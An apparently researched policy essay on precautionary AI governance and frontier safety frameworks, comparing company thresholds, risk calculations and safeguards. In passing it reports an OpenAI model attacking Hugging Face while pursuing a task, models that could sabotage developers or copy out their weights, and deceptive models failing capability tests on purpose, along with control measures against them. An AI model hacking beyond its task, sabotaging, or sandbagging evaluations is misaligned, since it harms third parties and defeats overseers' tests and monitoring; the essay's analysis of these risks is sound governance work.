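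Arbel and colleagues also think that many risks come from a model's design, that separate laws for each use would be slow to pass and full of gaps, and that some harms will be new. They mention an accident at OpenAI in which a coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward in training. The model learned to produce the text that people had rated worst, and the researchers, who were asleep, noticed only when training had finished. Laws about specific uses wouldn't have applied, because nobody had used the model yet.

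Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, draws the opposite conclusion. In AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), she argues that regulators developed their risk management for older "big data" systems and that it doesn't suit generative models. Her *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024) argues that this is because risk management depends on knowing what might go wrong, and generative models and the settings where people use them are too complex for that. In her view, no rule can prevent a harm that nobody could have foreseen, so some harm is inevitable while society learns. She prefers rules for specific uses. GovAI's *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that by 2022 the UK government was similarly directing existing regulators to govern AI at the point of use and avoiding direct regulation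 of the technology.

Howell agrees with Arbel's group that nobody can foresee everything a general-purpose model will do, but they disagree about how bad the first failures would be. If a bank's model wrongly refuses loans, the bank can compensate its customers and regulators can write a better rule, but if the first failure is a pandemic, it is too late to fix the harm afterward. Howell's argument is therefore more convincing for ordinary products than for the dangers that safety frameworks cover, some of which are specific enough to test for. In another piece for AEI, she gives a warning that applies directly to these frameworks, that risk management tools can give the public a false sense of security about dangers that aren't on a company's list.

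### Permission by default

Supporters of permissionless innovation, including Adam Thierer and ITIF, go further than Howell and would allow new technologies by default. They regard the benefits of AI as large and fairly certain, and its worst harms as speculative. They also think people learn what a technology does by using it. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that regulators should wait because they will know more later.

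The point about learning goes back to the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote in 1988 that precaution demands trial without error, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. Nobody can know how a first attempt will turn out, so a society that insisted on knowing would never attempt anything. Permission by default can still include rules. ITIF's 2019 report, for example, recommended pilot programmes, help for displaced workers and sector-by-sector solutions, and asked governments to hold AI to the same performance standards as humans.

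Arbel and colleagues reply that the benefits are as uncertain as the harms, and that the same AI often brings both. An AI that makes a country richer by replacing workers also puts those workers out of a job. They add that future generations can always choose to speed up, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Trial and error also works only if people can recover from the errors and someone can pay for the damage. A company that caused a pandemic would go bankrupt long before compensating the victims, so the threat of lawsuits is a weak deterrent against the largest harms.

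Part of the disagreement is about language. Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir object in the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* that some policymakers in the US and UK portray any precaution as luddism. A framework that delays one model by six weeks to add a filter is very different from both luddism and what Wildavsky criticized.

### Losing the lead to a careless rival

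Some opponents of precaution accept that the danger is real but think it pointless to act alone. They argue that if precaution makes a careful developer lose its lead to a less careful rival, the dangerous model will arrive anyway, with weaker safeguards. ITIF makes this argument about the United States and China, and companies, including Anthropic, make it about each other.

It is hard to assume that American caution would hand the lead in AI to a country with no rules, because China and the EU regulate AI too. Arbel and colleagues (2024) found that both had been more active than the United States in regulating AI development. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared countries against 15 kinds of rule that would produce evidence about AI risks, such as model registration and incident reporting. In February 2025, by its count, the EU had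 at least partly adopted 14 of them and China nine, while the United States had adopted one. These are rules on paper, and several of the Chinese ones come from laws about recommendation algorithms and synthetic media.

How much lead time a company loses also depends on the precaution. Taking six weeks to add a filter may barely affect its position, while pausing for a year could lose it first place. The competition argument is therefore strongest against long, unilateral pauses.

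Where its premises hold, they support common rules. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary guidelines to fail because they think competing companies have little incentive to be careful. A law that binds every company in a country removes the disadvantage of being the first to take precautions. Common rules are harder to establish between countries, because no one can impose them. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a country can show it is serious by regulating its own companies, and can restrict chip exports or investment in foreign AI firms. International cooperation has some legal precedent. In 2001 the law of the sea tribunal told Ireland and the United Kingdom that "prudence and caution" required them to share information about the risks of a nuclear fuel plant, though this is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to slow down.

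### How much evidence to wait for

The argument about evidence was central to a 2024 dispute over California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to build in a shutdown capability before training a model and to assess, before releasing it, whether it could cause critical harm. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Newsom later vetoed the bill, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". In the same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of the risks if they want "highly committal" policies.

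Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers, because a court might later see the record. A record without disasters can also mislead, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights. The tobacco industry spent years calling for more research in order to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues also note that five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors had industry ties that it didn't disclose, which is a fair complaint about disclosure but doesn't refute the article.

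Their main contribution is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule soon, such as a duty to test models and report the results, because the process rule will produce the missing evidence. They answer the objection that process rules lead to stricter ones later by saying that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people.

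A safety framework contains both process rules and substantive rules. Duties to run evaluations, publish results and report incidents are process rules, and the case for imposing them early is strong. Duties to withhold a model are substantive, so Casper and colleagues' argument doesn't settle when they should apply. Supporters of evidence-based policy now ask for many of the same process rules, including published safety frameworks and legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. The remaining disagreement is mostly about when a government or company should stop a release.

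A high standard of evidence also gives power to whoever holds the evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies the evidence that public comments bring to US federal agencies. It starts from the concern that companies can gain control of regulation by supplying large amounts of complex information. It distinguishes commenters who use evidence to promote one policy from "honest brokers", who use it to widen the range of policy options.

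The premise that dangerous capabilities are hypothetical has held up less well than any other in this debate. In March 2025 the Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) still argued that the severe harms under discussion were much like familiar internet harms, and rejected the idea of sudden leaps in capability. During 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both raised their assessments of the biological weapons risk from their new models, and several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. These developments make Gardiner's condition that a threat be realistic much easier to meet, and they weaken McGinnis's case for waiting. But capability tests don't measure the probability of a catastrophe, and they have no bearing on whether international law requires states to act.

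Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments, takes a middle position. He wants companies to adopt rough commitments early and revise them as they learn, since a company that waits for a mature science of AI risk may have no commitments when it needs them. A rough threshold also places little burden on a company until a model reaches it, and trying to apply it shows the company where the wording is vague. However, a company can also weaken its commitments, and reviewers concluded that four leading developers had done this with their pledges to pause. Early commitments are therefore more useful when the company must publish and explain each change, so that outsiders can tell whether it made the change because it learned something or only because the old commitment was inconvenient.

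## What a precautionary framework requires before deployment

A company's framework has to turn a general worry about catastrophe into a decision about a particular model, however much evidence the company decides to wait for. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this with methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It criticizes the companies' own frameworks for mostly ignoring those methods and setting no clear limit on risk. Without a limit, the risk can keep rising as models improve, and the company has no rule for deciding when its safeguards are no longer adequate.

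METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a finished framework might look like. METR wrote it for an imaginary developer, basing it mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. METR warns that its safeguards may not be sufficient, so the draft is a better guide to the order and timing of the steps than to how strict they should be.

Much of the work can come before the final training run. Campos and colleagues propose that a company study the risks, set its limit, choose its thresholds and predict which safeguards it will need while it is still planning the model. Once the model exists, the company only has to measure it and look for surprises. If a company starts the analysis when the model is ready to sell, the release has to wait until the analysis is finished.

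### Listing the risks

A developer starts with the risks that others have already described. Campos and colleagues would let it leave one out only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and the developer gives the reason in writing. METR's example framework always includes cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The developer adds any other risks that its model's abilities make relevant.

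Companies' frameworks differ in which risks they cover. According to METR, at the end of 2025 Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's also covered manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). Companies also remove risks from their frameworks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would handle persuasion outside its framework, through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

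A list can't include dangers that nobody has thought of. To find those, Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers from inside and outside the company explore the model without a fixed set of things to look for. Their example is long context, a model's ability to read a great deal of text in one conversation. A user could paste in a stack of biology papers that the model never saw in training. If the company had assumed that the model couldn't help with a weapon without that knowledge, it would have to redo its analysis. They also want companies to promise not to suppress what outside testers find.

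### Working out how harm would happen

A risk category such as "biological weapons" is too vague to test for. Risk modelling breaks the danger into steps that someone would have to complete, and estimates how likely each step is with and without the AI model's help. Nuclear and aviation engineers do this with event trees, which trace an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, to its possible consequences, and fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

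Suppose an attack requires four steps and an amateur has a one-in-ten chance at each. One attempt in 10,000 will succeed. A model that made one step certain would raise that to 1 in 1,000, and a model that made two steps certain would raise it to 1 in 100. The company should therefore test whether the model helps with the steps that stop most people, since a model that only improves a step amateurs already manage adds little risk. This stage should produce written scenarios that list the estimates and the methods and experts behind them, so that other people can challenge them.

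### Setting the risk tolerance

Campos and colleagues want companies eventually to express their risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity, such as an expected loss per year. Until the science allows that, a company can describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability. They illustrate this with a "No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. As an actual limit this would be very lax, since it would allow about one such attack a decade. The US aviation regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of non-stop flight by a single plane.

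Aviation regulators set the limit on acceptable risk, and Campos and colleagues think governments should do the same for AI through a democratic process. For now, each company implicitly sets its own limit whenever it decides that its safeguards are good enough. Campos and colleagues want companies to publish that limit as a figure, consult the public about it and justify any large departure from what other industries accept.

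### Pairing each danger with a control

A company can't directly measure the yearly probability of catastrophe, so it has to translate its risk tolerance into things it can measure. Campos and colleagues use two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a sign of how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a set of laboratory tasks. A key control indicator is a sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks they stop. The company sets a threshold for each and pairs them, so that if the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold.

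A control threshold makes the "then" part of an if-then commitment measurable. A company that promises only to fit a filter could keep that promise with one that hardly works. If it instead promises that the filter will stop 99% of serious attempts, it has set a control threshold that it can fail to meet.

The risk threshold also needs a real-world meaning. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large US company by 10 percentage points. A score on such tasks would be evidence of the risk a model poses, whereas a score on an ordinary benchmark may only rank models against each other.

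Imprecise wording can greatly change where a threshold falls. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in April that readers could have taken the original text to mean doubling the productivity of its researchers. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives an example. If developers normally get a ninefold improvement in a year from more computing power and better algorithms together, doubling the pace means getting two years' worth in one year, or an 81-fold improvement. Doubling researchers' output might achieve much less. METR's example framework sets its threshold at doubling the speed of researchers' work, so a model could cross it long before crossing Anthropic's.

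### One pass with numbers

Suppose Larkmoor is worried about small groups that try to make and release a pathogen. It estimates that there are 10 serious attempts a year, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without its new model and a 1 in 1,000 chance with it. Larkmoor will accept an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. The added risk is:

$$\text{added risk} = N \times (p_1 - p_0) \times f$$

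- **N** is the number of serious attempts a year.
- **p₀** and **p₁** are the chances that an attempt succeeds without and with the model's help.
- **f** is the share of attempts in which the safeguards fail and the group gets that help.

With no safeguards, *f* is 1 and the added risk is 10 × (0.001 − 0.00001) = 0.0099, or about 1 in 100 a year.

| Share of attempts in which safeguards fail | Added risk per year | Compared with the tolerance |
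|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0099 | 99 times too high |
| 5% | 0.000495 | About 5 times too high |
| 1% | 0.000099 | Just within it |

Larkmoor now has its two thresholds. If tests indicate that the model raises the chance of success to 1 in 1,000, the safeguards must fail in no more than about 1% of attempts. Any two of the tolerance, the danger and the safeguards determine the third. If Larkmoor's best filter fails 5% of the time and it won't change its tolerance, it can only release a weaker model that raises the chance of success to no more than about 1 in 4,800. Campos and colleagues expect this to be usual for the worst risks, because developers have few safeguards to choose from.

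Most of the inputs are guesses. Nobody has a reliable count of serious attempts, and a helpful model might encourage more people to try. Estimates of the chance of success with the model come from tests that only resemble the real task. An error in either number changes the added risk by about the same proportion, so doubling the number of attempts doubles the added risk. The chance of success without the model is just as uncertain, but it hardly matters here, because setting it to zero would raise the added risk only from 0.0099 to 0.01.

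Larkmoor has chosen a tolerance that allows its model to double the existing risk. Before the model, ten attempts a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, amounted to an annual risk of 1 in 10,000.

A precautionary reader would replace the best guesses with more pessimistic values that the evidence doesn't rule out. With 20 attempts a year and a 1 in 500 chance of success, the unprotected risk is about 0.04, so the safeguards may fail in no more than 0.25% of attempts. The filter that barely passed before now fails four times as often as allowed. But if the reader sets every input to its worst imaginable value, no safeguard will ever pass, and the calculation becomes the super-strong form of the precautionary principle. It is more useful to change the inputs one at a time, find which ones could reverse the decision, and ask Larkmoor for better evidence on those.

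The reader should also look for routes that the formula leaves out. If thieves steal the model's weights, *f* becomes 1. A 1% yearly chance that these groups obtain stolen weights would use up the whole tolerance, and together with the 1% filter it would bring the risk to about twice the permitted level. Attackers can also try several companies' models. If five equally capable models each have safeguards that fail independently in 1% of attempts, a group that tries them all will get help about 4.9% of the time. Each company could meet its control threshold while the total risk was almost five times what any of them had accepted.

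### Testing with a safety margin

The company has to find out whether the model has reached the risk threshold, but its tests can underestimate the risk. Testers may fail to get the model to perform at its best. The model may also improve after the test, through further training or better tools. A safety margin, like the "buffer" thresholds that the UK government suggested, allows for both.

Suppose Larkmoor sets its threshold at answering 50% of its biology questions as well as a trained biologist. It tests its models every six months, and they have been gaining about 10 points between tests. It thinks more skilled testers might get another 5 points out of them, so it should act at 35%. If progress speeds up, it has to test more often or act at a lower score.

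Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the early warnings from the company's first framework, calls their triggers "alert thresholds", and allows for more frequent tests if the buffer becomes too small. When a model triggers an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to being dangerous, and may update the threshold if it judges that the danger is still distant. This is sensible when the original threshold was wrong, but a company could also keep changing the threshold to avoid alerts, so the reasons for each change need to be on record.

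Google DeepMind also explains why the size of the margin depends on the danger. Criminals may work much harder than its own testers to get weapons advice out of a model, so tests for that danger have to be conservative. It doesn't expect anyone to work harder than it does to use its models for AI research, so when assessing that danger it can also look at how much the models have sped up its own work.

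METR found that seven of the twelve published frameworks commit to testing hard enough to find a model's full ability, making this one of the less common commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound, because later tools and prompting methods may reveal more ability in the same model.

The right size for a margin is hard to determine. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. When the company reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish that margin, and that nobody could predict one with confidence. It had relied on rough forecasts instead. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

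A forecast can be enough to meet a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress is met if the company observes the doubling or expects it. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet it. Five days before the determination, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. If a framework's safety margin works, its thresholds will often be crossed while the current risk is still low.

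### Putting safeguards in place and measuring them

Companies usually combine several layers of protection against misuse. Anthropic's 2024 plan had four: controls on who gets access, filters that check requests and answers in real time, monitoring that reviews conversations afterwards, and a team that quickly closes loopholes. METR's example adds identity checks before a customer can use the most dangerous abilities.

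The control indicator has to measure what these layers achieve together against a determined person. The 1% in Larkmoor's calculation is the share of weapons projects in which the safeguards fail, and a single project may involve many requests. If a filter misses 1% of forbidden requests and a group tries 20 independent wordings, at least one will get through 18% of the time. To keep the project's failure rate at 1%, the filter could miss only about one request in 2,000, unless Larkmoor bans the group's accounts after the first few tries.

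Showing that a failure rate is low takes a lot of testing. Larkmoor would need about 300 simulated weapons projects without a single success to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. After 100 projects without a success, it could only rule out a rate above 3%, three times the acceptable rate. Both figures assume that the simulated attackers are as good as real ones.

Anthropic has tried to improve its simulated attackers. It aimed to find ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October, after comparing an automated attack system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters since April. Anthropic judged the comparison itself, but a low failure rate is more informative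 when the attacker is stronger.

Control thresholds can also cover monitoring. After one of its models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI built a system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. An outsider with access to the logs could check whether alerts arrive within that time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

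A framework also needs a security target for the model's weights. Many frameworks use a scale from the US research organisation RAND, on which a higher level means protection against stronger attackers. METR's example requires level 3, which should stop most malicious attackers, before the company even develops a model that can help novices make weapons. It also suggests filtering hazardous biology out of the training data to keep the model from gaining that ability.

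Published frameworks often don't specify the required controls. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's 2025 version isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't set the level of assurance that safeguards must provide. A company could run every test on time and still decide for itself, after seeing the results, what counts as good enough.

### Making the argument, the decision and the rule for stopping

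The company then has to explain why this evidence shows that the risk is acceptable. A safety case should connect the scenarios, the test results and the measured safeguards to the risk tolerance, so that a reader who rejects one step can see which other steps depend on it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about sabotage by the company's own models into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that the company's list of scenarios is sufficient. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may notice they are in a test more often than Anthropic believes. OpenAI's governance framework calls for a written justification that includes the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. Stating these conditions is useful because a safety case for a model with one set of tools may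 be wrong a month after customers connect the model to other tools.

Someone has to accept or reject the safety case. Campos and colleagues divide the work into three roles. A risk owner manages a particular risk, the board oversees senior managers' decisions about it, and an independent audit function can challenge them without pressure from colleagues. None of these roles can block a model unless the framework grants that power. In METR's example framework, a governance board and an outside organisation must both approve the safety case before the company internally uses a model that can automate AI research.

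At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on risk, and normally inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The board and the trust must approve the decision if it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. This argument is the most open to abuse, so the extra approval is a useful check.

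The last component is a rule for what happens when the safeguards miss their threshold. Campos and colleagues would have the company pause development until the safeguards meet it. To be usable, such a rule has to specify whether release, internal use or training stops. In METR's comparison, six companies' frameworks had conditions for halting both deployment and development. Those of Amazon, Naver and xAI covered only deployment, those of Magic and NVIDIA covered only development, and Cohere's covered neither. The rule also needs to specify what evidence would allow work to resume and who judges that evidence. Otherwise, managers can end a pause whenever they lose patience.

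### What must come before internal use

A company's own staff usually work with a model before any customer does. Before staff start, the company should have finished the risk analysis, set its thresholds, secured the weights and tested the model. The other safeguards that must be ready depend on the danger, and METR's example sorts them by stage.

| Danger | Before or during development | Before internal use | Before release |
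|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Security that stops most thieves | Nothing further | Identity checks, monitoring, refusals and filters |
| Chemical and biological weapons | The same security | Nothing further | The same types of measure, plus thousands of hours of red teaming without finding a universal way past them |
| Automated AI research | Security against insiders and the model itself; disclosure of the ability | Limits and monitoring to prevent sabotage; an approved safety case | Monitoring of how customers use the ability |
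| Sabotage by the model | Security against the model copying itself out; training that discourages sabotage | Monitoring of its reasoning, limited permissions, human approval of high-stakes decisions | Joint precautions with customers in critical fields |

The reasoning behind the table is that weapons advice becomes dangerous when it reaches the public, while a model that automates research or sabotages its developer can cause harm inside the company. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) give the same reason for extending Google DeepMind's safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities.

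The blank for cyberattacks now looks like a mistake. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face was trying to complete a task, not following an outside criminal's request. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking, it applied controls to its own use of the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring of the model's reasoning, including during training and evaluation. The company also paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new standard. A precautionary framework should therefore require containment and monitoring before anyone runs a model that can hack on its own, even in a test.

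The lack of a requirement for internal use is easier to defend for biological weapons, since an employee would have to misuse the model on purpose. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough to address that risk. METR's 2023 advice was stricter and ruled out internal use as well.

### What three companies require at the same threshold

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have a threshold for models that help people with limited skills or resources to make known types of biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls this level "High". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the EU, uses the same definition but calls it "Tier 2". OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation for managing its most serious risks, but the company began rewriting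 it in August.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with low to medium resources | People with a basic technical background |
| What the model enables | Creating known threats | Extra expected harm on a severe scale | Making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it, with potential for catastrophe |
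| Safeguards before release | Enough to bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level | The same, with a safety case | Filters at least as robust as an earlier named version, controls on exemptions, red teaming and bug bounties |
| Security for the weights | Appropriate controls during development | Recommended level just above RAND's level 2, or whatever it judges adequate | Existing security controls, or better |
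| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| If safeguards fall short | No release until they are sufficient | No release until the governance function accepts the risk | No automatic halt at this threshold |

The companies define their thresholds slightly differently. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but not spread it would cross OpenAI's threshold and might not cross Anthropic's. They also use different baselines. OpenAI compares the model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Fixed baselines like these are precautionary, because a company that compared each model with the latest rival could find every time that its model gave almost no additional help.

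However, when Google DeepMind later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected. It may also accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It recommends less security than METR's example because it considers the amateurs who would gain most from the model unlikely to be able to steal it. This reasoning does not account for a more skilled thief who steals the weights and posts them online for everyone else.

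Anthropic is the most specific about safeguards. An outsider can ask whether its filters are still at least as robust as the named version, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide for themselves what counts as "acceptable". But Anthropic is the least committed to stopping. Its policy separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations call for a strong argument that the model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, which Anthropic expects to provide but doesn't guarantee. It promises to delay a model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, but only if the model crosses its AI research threshold. Helping novices make weapons wouldn't trigger that promise.

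Anthropic's reason for the change is competitive pressure from less careful rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about such constraints is, on balance, better than commitments a company won't follow in practice, but that the effect will depend on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how other companies react. The change still has a drawback for outsiders, who could once compare a release with a condition for stopping and now, at this threshold, have to judge Anthropic's reasons for going ahead.

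None of the three gives the numbers needed to repeat Larkmoor's calculation. OpenAI comes closest. Its governance framework defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but it doesn't state how likely such an incident would have to be before the company held a model back.

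## Deciding when the evidence is inconclusive

Tests often fail to show which side of a capability threshold a model is on. The company can then treat the threshold as crossed and add the safeguards, wait for better evidence, or argue that the model is still below it. Waiting is only precautionary if the company holds the model back in the meantime. If it releases the model while testing continues, it is in effect treating the model as below the threshold.

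### How tests become inconclusive

Suppose Larkmoor thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model could help a novice make a pathogen. It gives the model a set of biology questions that 95% of dangerous models would pass, but so would 60% of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is:

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.6} \approx 0.15$$

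A pass raises the chance only from 10% to 15%, while a fail would cut it to 1.4%. Once models know so much biology that all of them pass, safe or not, Larkmoor learns nothing from the result, so the chance stays at 10%.

Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. When a study takes longer than building the next model, waiting for better evidence means getting results about an older model.

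Larkmoor doesn't need to resolve the ambiguity before fitting a filter. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one, as in the earlier example, the filter is worth fitting when the chance of danger is above about 1 in 8,000. Deciding whether to release the filtered model is harder. At a 15% chance of danger, release is worthwhile only if the filter prevents more than about 94% of the harm.

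### Treating the threshold as crossed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), as a precaution. It hadn't established that the model could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, but it couldn't rule this out as it had for earlier models. The safeguards include filters for weapons requests and tighter security for the model's weights.

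According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had since October 2024 required an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold if it couldn't make the case.

The stronger safeguards proved feasible, and Anthropic later judged their cost to the company reasonable. But eight days before the release, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the change extended this to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get unguarded help through a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, than through stolen weights. That is plausible, but the change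 also made the standard easier to meet just before it applied to Anthropic.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system met its definition of "High" capability, which was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It rated the system High as a precaution and activated the safeguards for that level.

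These decisions protected users and the public without settling whether the models were dangerous. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". A company can justify a filter on its own product by saying that it can't rule out a danger, but it needs stronger evidence to persuade a rival to slow down.

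### Arguing that the model is below the threshold

Anthropic took a different course with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals, and explain how it had reduced them.

On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it now published the one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore denied that the threshold's reporting duty applied, but produced much the same kind of document as that duty required.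 This is a sensible hedge when the extra work is only a report, but it would be a poor substitute for a safeguard.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3, but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might give the wrong answer for the next generation. One of the tests he discusses checked whether the model could choose the best moments for harmful actions. The testers had not drawn out the model's full ability, which undermined Anthropic's confidence in the result. Mowshowitz would assume that future models have this ability even if they fail the test, because a deceptive model would have a reason to fail. A test for deception is uninformative if dangerous models can fail it on purpose, which is a different problem from that of biology tests, which become uninformative when safe models pass them too.

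Two weeks after the statement about Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its framework with version 3, which has a different threshold for AI research. Under the current version, 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met "if we determine" that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold therefore remains unmet if the company can't decide, and the company no longer has to show that a model is far from it.

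Anthropic has also revised the definition as its models have improved. In July 2026 it specified that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. The aim is to detect AI progress that accelerates itself, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revision may well describe that danger better, but it excludes a situation that some readers would have counted as crossing the threshold.

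Waiting for clear evidence is especially risky with this threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. Benchmark scores reveal faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by letting the company count an acceleration that it only expects, as it did in November.

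### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

At the highest thresholds, a precautionary rating can require a company to stop developing a model. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development as well as before release. The company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

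This was the level that OpenAI couldn't rule out for GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability when it paused some of its internal work. Stronger evidence came later, on 1 December 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

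The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. But the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards, so it measured the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the rating did not lead to an indefinite halt. The framework allows development to resume once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI decides what is adequate. An outsider would need to know when OpenAI set the Critical standard, what the standard required and which work continued before it was set to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise.

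### From a promise to pause to version 3

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was once among the clearest in the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk below acceptable levels.

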